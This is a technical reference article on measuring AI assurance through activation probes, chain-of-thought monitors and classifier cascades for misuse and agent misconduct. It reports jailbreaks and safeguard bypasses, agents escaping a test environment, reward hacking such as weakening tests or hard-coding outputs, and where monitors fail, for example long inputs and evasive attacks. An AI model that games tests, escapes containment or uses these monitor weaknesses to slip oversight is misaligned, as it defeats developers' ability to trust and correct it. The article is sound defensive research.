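# Interpretability and Control Methods That Measurably Improve Assurance of Deployed AI Systems

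## What counts as a measurable gain in assurance?

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system will stay within stated limits. AI developers and regulators took the idea from software engineering. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, traces the phrase "justified confidence" to international software standards. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems* (2021), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from several parties, and arranging it in a logical argument for the decision-maker. However, *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, reports Lukasz Szpruch's view that AI assurance has no fixed definition yet.

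The definition requires someone to state the limits, because nobody can measure progress towards being safe in general. It also requires evidence that people other than the developer can check, which is hard when the evidence lies inside a proprietary model. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that without access to model internals, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous safety claims.

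Testing alone provides limited assurance when the stakes are high. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the classical engineering position that very high confidence also requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation. That understanding is mostly missing for large language models, because training produced the rules they follow and no engineer wrote them down. Developers have responded by trying to interpret the models' internals after training and by building protections that do not depend on the model behaving well.

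### The basic terms

Interpretability methods explain or predict a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged these methods uncommon in safety evaluation and not known to be competitive with other techniques. A large part of the question here is whether that judgement still holds, and for which tasks.

Control means measures meant to keep a system safe even if the model behaves badly, such as monitoring, restricted access and the power to stop it. A filter that blocks the answer when a model fails to refuse a dangerous request is an example of control, but the model's learned tendency to refuse is not.

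Both families of methods need something to observe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists four options in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*: internal activations, the chain of thought, the actions a system takes in the outside world, and the messages AI agents send each other.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those lists and scores them for one property, such as a request for help with an attack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind trains one. The developers run example prompts with known labels through the model,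 save the activations from a middle layer, and fit the probe to tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, w and b are the values that training sets, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system can refuse, or call in a more careful check. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost.

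A probe is both an interpretability method and a control method, since it reads a model's internals and usually serves as a monitor. But it doesn't explain much, because it can sort prompts well without anyone knowing which feature of the text it detects.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. A person or a second model can read it for signs of intent to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several laboratories recommend investing in this monitoring but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

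A "deployed system" here includes the model and the filters, tools and permissions around it, and "deployed" covers both public products and a laboratory's internal use of its own models. Deployment usually means release to the public, and California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the statute (2025), defines it as making a model available to third parties. But the same law also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains this provision by the risks that can come from models only employees use. Those models may well be the strongest in existence. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some may never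 reach the market.

### A safer model, a better safeguard, better evidence

Claims of progress often conflate a safer model, a better safeguard, and better evidence about safety. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes helps people break into other people's computers. If its developer retrains it to decline most such requests, the model is safer, although the filter around it is unchanged and nobody has yet measured the difference. If the developer instead leaves the model alone and installs a filter that stops those requests before they reach it, the safeguard has improved, but the model would still help anyone who got past the filter. If the developer changes neither, but hires testers to spend a month trying to obtain forbidden help and publishes how often they succeeded, the product is the same, but customers and regulators now have evidence of how well it resists misuse.

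Better evidence can lower confidence in a product. If the testers succeed twice as often as the developer had assumed, confidence should fall, but the assurance work was still successful.

The division follows how researchers already organise the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sorts technical work into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment, and adds society's resilience to failures as a fourth area.

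*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a real improvement from rebuilding the filters that Anthropic places around its Claude models to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This improvement does not show how willingly Claude would answer without the filters.

A test score can also stay the same while the evidence it provides weakens. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's test results. The model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning it recognised that it might be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. It seems safer to conclude only that the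 same score now supports less confidence, since the model may be no worse.

One kind of improvement can undermine another. Bengio and colleagues note that training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead. The chain-of-thought monitor would then raise fewer alarms, but the developer would have less reason to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

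A measurable gain in assurance requires a stated quantity, a comparison (before and after, or with and without the method), and a result that should change a careful outsider's confidence. Unmeasured improvements in a model's safety are welcome, but they do not meet these criteria.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor's detection rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. People confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged cases that are harmless, and the two can differ greatly.

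Suppose 1,000,000 exchanges pass through a system and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 999,490 | about 999,491 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor catches 9 of the 10, and fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. In general, with detection rate d, false positive rate f and base rate b,

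precision = d·b / ( d·b + f·(1 − b) )

Even with a perfect detection rate, only 10 of 510 alarms would be correct, just under 2%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall about 55-fold, to roughly 0.0009%. The share of correct alarms depends just as much on the base rate. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, and simulates live traffic in which 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. At that base rate, about 95% of the example monitor's alarms would be correct. On a test set in which half the cases are harmful, the figure would exceed 99.9%, but a developer could learn almost nothing from it about how the monitor would perform at the example's original base rate.

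The harm from low precision depends on what an alarm triggers. If it blocks the answer, about 500 harmless users in a million get no answer. If it sends the transcript to a human reviewer, someone has to read 509 transcripts to find nine harmful ones. A second automatic check can handle far more alarms. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the first-stage probe passes about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 cases per million, to a classifier that uses more compute. Refusing all of these would be intolerable, but the system ends up blocking only about 0.05% of queries.

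The inputs to the formula are less reliable than they look. A false positive rate depends on the harmless cases used to measure it. In the prompt-injection experiments, a standard probe flagged a median of 80% of one set of harmless cases matched to the attacks and 98% of another. Training on such matched cases reduced these figures to 17% and 11% in applications included in the probe's training. The standard probe had evidently learned to rely a good deal on the context around an attack. The rate also depends on the threshold and the model version, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) documents that it can change after a harmless update.

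Detection rates are hard to measure on live traffic because nobody knows how many bad cases there were. When AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its evaluations, its staff estimated how many cases the monitor missed by using examples they had identified by hand. They treat the resulting counts as lower bounds.

### A five-step scale of evidence

Results in this field range from patterns in laboratory datasets to live alarms that alerted on-call staff, and a common scale makes them easier to compare. The scale below was developed for this reference, and no standards body has adopted it.

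1. The signal exists. Someone has shown that a measurement goes with the property of interest, for example that a probe tends to score harmful prompts above harmless ones (AUROC is the usual summary). The prompt-injection probes show how little this settles, since a signal can be real and still track the wrong thing.

2. It beats the available alternative on unseen data. The alternative is whatever the developer could otherwise have used, often a second language model reading the same text. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with prompted Gemini models on test data that differed deliberately from the training data. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. An equal result at that price counts as a win where the alternative is too expensive to run on everything.

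3. It works at an affordable false positive rate on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That is a share of all queries and not strictly a false positive rate, though the two nearly coincide if almost all traffic is harmless. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. An earlier published version had refused 0.38%, but in the team's own side-by-side table the previous generation stands at 0.073%.

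4. It holds under determined testing. Red-teamers, people who try to defeat a safeguard in order to test it, spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the same system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

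5. It has changed a decision or prevented harm. The decision has to concern the system under watch, such as stopping a run or delaying a release. A developer's choice to install the monitor does not count.

Results on the fourth step depend heavily on who does the testing. In tests of an intermediate version of Anthropic's filters, participants in the paid testing programme found no attack that worked across all the target questions, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

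At the fifth step, it is easy to confuse a real event with a reconstruction. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes one of each. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The alarm changed what people did, because the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI also replayed the record of an earlier incident, in which its agents had escaped their test environment and later broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the new safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is good evidence that the monitor can detect that sequence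 of events, but the monitor's designers already knew about the incident, and no one had to act on the alarm.

The steps rank kinds of evidence, not the size of a benefit, and a method can reach a higher step after skipping a lower one. OpenAI's September alarm belongs on the fifth step, but it doesn't show whether a cheaper monitor would have caught the same breach, which is the question at the second step. A single catch also doesn't give a detection rate, because that requires knowing how many breaches went unflagged.

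## Do activation probes improve safeguards against misuse?

Activation probes have made it possible to screen all of a model's traffic for dangerous requests and answers with much less computation. It is less certain that they have made screening harder to defeat, because almost all the evidence on that point comes from tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the two best documented cases in January 2026. Anthropic added a probe to the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind developed probes to screen prompts to Gemini for cyberattack requests.

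### How a probe scores an exchange

Before any averaging, a linear probe gives the token at position t a weighted sum of its activations plus a constant:

zₜ = w·xₜ + b

Statisticians call zₜ a logit. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability that the text is harmful, 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%.

Training on labelled examples adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce a penalty. The penalty is −log(p) for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the probability of harm that the probe assigns, so a mistake adds far more to the penalty when p is close to 0 or 1 than when it is close to 0.5. Training the probe does not change the guarded model. A probe has few adjustable values compared with a language model, so a modest number of examples can be enough. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training prompts for their Gemini probes.

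The labels usually apply to a whole exchange (the user's prompt and the model's answer), but the probe produces a score at every token. Averaging the token scores works if the text is complete, but a filter that has to stop an answer partway through needs a running score.

Cunningham and colleagues get one by smoothing. During training, the score at each position is the mean of the last 16 logits, so a single stray value cannot condemn a whole answer. In use they replace this with an exponential moving average,

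sₜ = α·zₜ + (1 − α)·sₜ₋₁

where α sets how much the newest token counts. The system then has to remember only one number between tokens.

They also changed the training penalty. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph, because half of the exchanges containing it are labelled "harmful". To avoid this, the team weights the penalty at each position in proportion to exp(s̄ₜ), where s̄ₜ is the smoothed logit. A position with a smoothed logit of 3 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a smoothed logit of −2. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm. This suits a filter in which one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

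Each change helped in tests, and the two together helped most. A probe that used activations from every layer missed about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks, and probes that used fewer layers missed more. Even an all-layer probe needs very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

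### Anthropic's filters before and after the probe

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters whose training data come from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model past its safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Those filters also increased computation by 23.7% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made them awkward to deploy widely.

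The first generation used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, so neither processed the whole exchange. An answer that looks harmless by itself can be plainly harmful when read with the question. The new exchange classifier is a single language model that checks the prompt, then rechecks it together with the answer so far as each batch of tokens is added. Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in it at about half the previous rate, but it needed 50% more computation than the classifiers it replaced.

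Most of the remaining work aimed to reduce that cost. The team first built a cascade of two language models. The smaller model screens everything, and the larger one judges only what the smaller one flags.

In the final version a linear probe replaces the smaller language model. It scores every exchange as Claude writes, and when the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that the team built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The decision then rests on both scores:

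z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would go through even though the probe alone would have stopped it.

The probe's score remains useful after a stronger classifier has examined the case because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared them on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain harmful information, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku-based classifier, and the two combined let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two language models helped much less, since their scores tended to rise and fall together. The team chose how to weight the two scores using the test data, which slightly inflates the result,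 though equal weights did almost as well.

In the same experiments, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which is a reason not to use it by itself.

### Where the fortyfold saving comes from

Cunningham and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compare four systems. The table shows the computation each one needs relative to the previous generation, the high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found in it, and the share of production traffic it refused.

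| System | Relative computation | Vulnerabilities found | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The headline saving of about fortyfold is the step from 150 to 3.5. The average cost of a cascade per exchange is

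C = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the fraction of exchanges that the first stage passes on. A probe costs almost nothing, so c₁ is close to zero, and on live traffic f was about 0.055. This gives C ≈ 0.055·c₂. Escalating only some exchanges therefore saves at most 1/0.055, or about eighteenfold, compared with running the same second stage on everything.

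The fortyfold figure uses a different baseline, the older exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new second-stage classifier, built on the newer Haiku model with a more efficient processing pipeline, uses a third as much compute as the old one. Multiplying eighteen by three gives about 54, which is more than enough to account for the reported reduction.

This estimate is too high, since the table implies a 43-fold saving. The formula also overestimates the saving for the earlier cascade. That cascade's first stage used a third as much compute as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the formula gives C = (0.33 + 0.10)·c₂, or roughly a sevenfold saving on the old classifier, while the team reports 5.4-fold. Both estimates are about 27% too high. The newer classifier may therefore save closer to 2.4-fold than threefold once it runs inside a cascade, perhaps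 because the escalated exchanges are longer than average, though the published figures do not settle this.

Replacing the first of the cascade's two language models with a probe cut computation from 27.8 to 3.5, about eightfold. Most of the saving came from removing that model, which had accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation. The rest came from passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%. Newer models, better engineering and the cascade design had already reduced computation 5.4-fold.

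The comparison of about 1% extra computation with 23.7% also needs qualifying, because the same filter adds a larger percentage when the guarded model uses less computation. Anthropic estimated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, while the trial on live traffic used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Refusals and red-teaming

Only part of this evidence comes from live traffic. The final system's 5.5% escalation rate and 0.05% refusal rate come from a month-long background trial that began on 1 December 2025. That refusal rate is 87% lower than the first published version's 0.38%, but the probe did not cause the drop, since the two intermediate systems had no probe and their refusal rates were slightly lower still, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These rates come from different weeks and different Claude models, so the differences between the last three systems may mean little. The probe seems to have reduced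 computation while losing at most a little of the earlier improvement in refusals. The trial does not provide a detection rate.

The evidence on robustness comes from red-teaming. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to participants who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Participants found only one in the final system in over 1,700 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that works on all eight questions. Participants had found four in the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours each, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

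The vulnerability rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries, but the counts behind these rates are small. If the final system were no better than the previous generation, testers would find between three and four vulnerabilities on average in its 198,000 queries, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as good as the cascade of two language models, that chance would be about 50%. Both estimates crudely treat discoveries as independent random events. Anthropic also changed the rewards, four of the eight questions and the Claude model being guarded between campaigns. The red-teaming is therefore good evidence that the final system is hard to break, at least for participants in a bounty programme, but weak evidence that the probe made it harder to break.

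The best support for that second claim is the test on recorded attacks, where adding the probe reduced the number that got through. However, nobody was adapting those attacks to the probe. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. This is plausible, but the red-teamers attacked the combined system, so their results don't isolate the probe's effect. A filter's strength also depends on the software around its classifiers. During development, the team found that ordinary faults in that software could let harmful exchanges through as effectively as a jailbreak.

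### Why Gemini's probes failed on long inputs

Google DeepMind's probes have a harder task because requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble security staff's defensive questions and have much in common with everyday programming. Kramár and colleagues studied prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and did not monitor its answers.

The researchers' main obstacle was prompt length. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, but they trained nearly all their probes on short prompts because the activations of very long prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory. When they did train a probe on long prompts, training cost 22 times as much.

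A probe that averages over tokens fails on long inputs because harmless tokens dilute the signal from harmful ones. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens with a logit of 5 each, and harmless tokens have a logit of −1, then adding 100 harmless tokens gives a mean of 2 and the probe fires. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the mean is about −1 and the probe misses the request.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives yⱼ for token j, and then computes

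score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here v gives each token's score, as w does in a linear probe, and q determines how much that token counts. Training sets both. (The full version adds up several such scores, called heads, each with its own q and v.) Suspicious tokens can now count for more, but 900,000 small weights still add up and can still hide the signal.

The team's MultiMax probe finds the highest-scoring token for each head and adds those scores together, so extra harmless text cannot dilute them. But a million-token prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a harmless token that scores high by chance. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads missed none of the attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts, too many for it to be useful.

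The team chose a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. Their design slides a 10-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average as the score. One stray token is less likely to raise an alarm, because its neighbours usually pull the window's average down, and text outside the window doesn't affect that average. Anthropic smooths over 16 tokens for the same reason.

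The table shows the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the same prompts and instructed to look for misuse. For harmless inputs, the error rate is the share wrongly flagged, and for attacks it is the share missed.

| Input | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
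| Harmless: short, about security | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: long, ordinary | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: several turns, about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attack: short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack: long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack: over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
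| Attack: generated to evade detection | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design largely solves the length problem without any long training examples. It helps much less with conversations that become harmful over several turns, where it misses about a quarter of attacks. This may be partly because only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were attacks of that kind. It also misses more than 40% of the attacks that another model generated to evade detection, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash misses.

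The finding that these probes roughly match Gemini models is based on an average of very uneven results. The average weights false alarms on ordinary traffic far more heavily than missed attacks, because almost all real traffic is harmless. On this measure, the selected probe has an error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers first used a measure that gave missed attacks even less weight, and on it the probe had a lower error than Flash (0.88% against 1.32%). They abandoned that measure because it led to thresholds that missed too many attacks. Whether the probe or the language model is the better monitor therefore depends partly on how harmful one considers a missed attack compared with a false alarm.

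The gain over older probes is much better supported. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, and when it resampled those runs to account for chance, the selected probe beat the linear probes every time. The differences among the team's best designs were too small to rank them. The team also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve found designs based on maxima on its own, and the best of them performed about as well as the selected probe.

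On 12 public datasets whose test examples resembled the training examples, an ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other method. The new designs therefore seem worth their complexity mainly when inputs in deployment differ from the training data, as very long prompts do here.

### Pairing a probe with a language model

At a false alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts, the probe would wrongly flag 7,000 requests in every million. Few developers would accept refusing that many, which is a strong practical reason to use the probe as a first stage.

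Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification if the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a Gemini model. Anthropic's version instead sends every high-scoring exchange to the second stage, so the probe can't block an exchange on its own.

Kramár and colleagues report that this pair misses fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model on less than 10% of inputs. The probe's cost is again negligible, so the cascade formula reduces to C ≈ f·c₂. With f below 0.1, the pair costs less than a tenth as much as running the language model on every input. At one setting, the pair had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

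Adding a probe that takes little compute can improve on a much more capable language model used alone. The language model gets some cases wrong that the probe classifies confidently and correctly, and the cascade never sends those cases to the language model. Cunningham and colleagues found the same thing in Claude, where the probe and the external classifier failed on different exchanges.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Most settings of the cascade have overlapping error bars, and the researchers drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which could make the best point look slightly better than it is. There is strong evidence that the cascade is about as accurate as the language model alone at a small fraction of the cost, but only suggestive evidence that it is more accurate.

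The paper states that its findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and specifies elsewhere that these probes target cyberattacks. A separate team at Google added them to the product. The paper does not identify which probe design is running or what happens when it fires, and it gives no error rate from live use. Some of the harmless test prompts came from real users of Google products, with personal details removed, but the researchers scored them offline. The experiments compare the probes directly with language models doing the same job, so the entire measured gain is attributable to the probes, but it was not measured in the deployed system.

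### The same design against cyberattacks on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic also applied its two-stage design to cyber misuse. That month it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic and a language-model classifier that judges what the probe flags. The system again combines the classifier's judgment with the probe's score. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

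Anthropic tested these safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to build working exploits for known flaws in a web browser's code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. Because all the tasks were offensive, the test does not measure false alarms. It also does not separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company's own tests suggest that the bypass exposed little that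 wasn't already available, since several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

Some of the false alarms were intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At first, it blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the biology classifier's rules, with more careful exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Anthropic attributes this improvement to the new rules and training data, and its account does not mention probes.

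## Can activation probes catch agents that cheat or exceed their instructions?

In staged tests, activation probes separate cheating and sabotage from honest work very well, often with an AUROC above 0.98. There is much less evidence from agents in ordinary use. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, notes that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probe systems both focus on misuse by people. According to Business Today, OpenAI uses activation probes as a first screening layer for its agents, but the most detailed results still come from research datasets.

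### Why conduct is harder to judge than a request

A filter can often detect misuse from one request and one answer, but an agent may cheat or exceed its instructions through a sequence of actions that each look normal. For example, deleting a failing test is ordinary maintenance if the test was wrong, but it is cheating if the test was right and the agent's code was wrong.

*Beyond the Prompt* describes a monitor at Snowflake, a data-platform company, that reads the full record of an agent's session and does not use a probe. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from Snowflake's internal data and confirmed 21 detections. Another 561, or 92%, were authorised engineering and security work that resembled an attack. Probes would also have to distinguish this kind of harmless work from real attacks.

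The labels are uncertain too. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, collects 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. METR presumes 8,229 of them to be benign, but nobody reviewed those by hand, and it expects about 6% of their labels, nearly 500, to be wrong. If those runs do contain misconduct, a perfect monitor would flag them all and, measured against the labels, would have a false positive rate of about 6%.

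Real examples of misconduct are also few. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem on spam and honesty tasks. With one to ten bad examples, probes did better on average when trained with many harmless examples than with an equal number. Adding bad examples written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the real ones, although too many generated examples made the probe worse.

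Because labelled examples of misconduct are scarce, most researchers instruct or train a model to misbehave. This produces plenty of examples, but a probe that detects misconduct in these models may miss it in a model that wasn't instructed or trained to misbehave.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task through a shortcut its designers did not intend. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability startup Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three common agent benchmarks. The study tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

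These rates depend on a broad definition of cheating. Goodfire's examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory when the instructions call for solving the problem. Copying breaks an instruction, but reasoning about hidden tests may not, since a careful programmer also thinks about how others will check the code. A narrower definition would lower the rates and change what a probe should flag.

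The team found an internal signal for reward hacking by taking a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation vector over examples with the behaviour, and μ₋ is the average over examples without it. The dot product θ·x scores new activations x, as w·x does in a linear probe.

To check what the signal meant, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another was about a program that hid information in an image so it could reconstruct the original later. The signal therefore extends well beyond code. But these passages only discuss cheating, so the signal evidently responds to the topic as well as to the conduct.

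Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. The extra catches are a good reason to run a probe alongside a text monitor, but they do not show that the probe could replace the monitor, which may catch cases the probe misses.

The company suggests using the probes to pause runs in progress and to find, before training continues, broken tasks that encourage cheating. Training and evaluation are good settings for a monitor if cheating is as common there as in these benchmarks. If half of all runs contain cheating, about 95% of alarms would be correct for a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate.

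### Goodfire's hosted monitors

In October 2026 Goodfire launched commercial monitors for open models hosted by Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses. Goodfire's own measurements for Kimi K3 show a detection rate of 93% for malicious sessions, a false positive rate of 5.5%, and a cost of about $185 per million exchanges.

At that false positive rate, a customer with 10,000 harmless sessions a day would get about 550 false alarms. If there were also 10 malicious sessions a day, fewer than 2% of the monitor's alarms would be correct, and if there were 100, about 14% would be. Malicious sessions would have to make up about 5.6% of all traffic before half the alarms were correct.

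Reviewing the false alarms could easily cost more than running the monitor. If each session contains 50 exchanges, screening 10,000 sessions costs about $93. If a person needs ten minutes to review each false alarm, 550 of them take about 92 hours. The monitor is therefore much more practical as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage would have to clear about 98% of the harmless sessions it received to leave a human reviewer with ten false alarms a day, and Snowflake's experience suggests that this takes a lot of context about who authorised what.

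The malicious sessions may also include ones in which a person directs the agent to do harm, so the 93% is not necessarily the rate at which the monitors catch an agent that misbehaves on its own.

### Does a probe detect the topic or the conduct?

A probe for cheating may learn to detect something that merely accompanies cheating, just as the prompt-injection probes relied on the context around an attack. If the cheating examples come mostly from hard problems, the probe may learn to recognise hard problems and then flag honest agents working on them.

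An early reward-hacking monitor is open to this objection. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned small models on either examples of reward hacking or ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart. Such a classifier can succeed by recognising the fine-tuning, regardless of what the model does in a given answer. The researchers did compare the classifiers' outputs with GPT-4o's judgments of individual answers, and agreement was fairly good but varied across models.

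Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, designed their test to rule out part of this problem. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, attempt programming problems in up to three rounds. In one setting it could edit both the tests and its solution, and in the other only its solution. A GPT-5.4 judge labelled most of the runs for shortcuts such as weakening a test or hard-coding the expected output. A fixed rule labelled the remaining runs, which had failed the tests and left them unchanged, as free of shortcuts. The researchers calculated AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so recognising which problems invite cheating could not raise a monitor's score.

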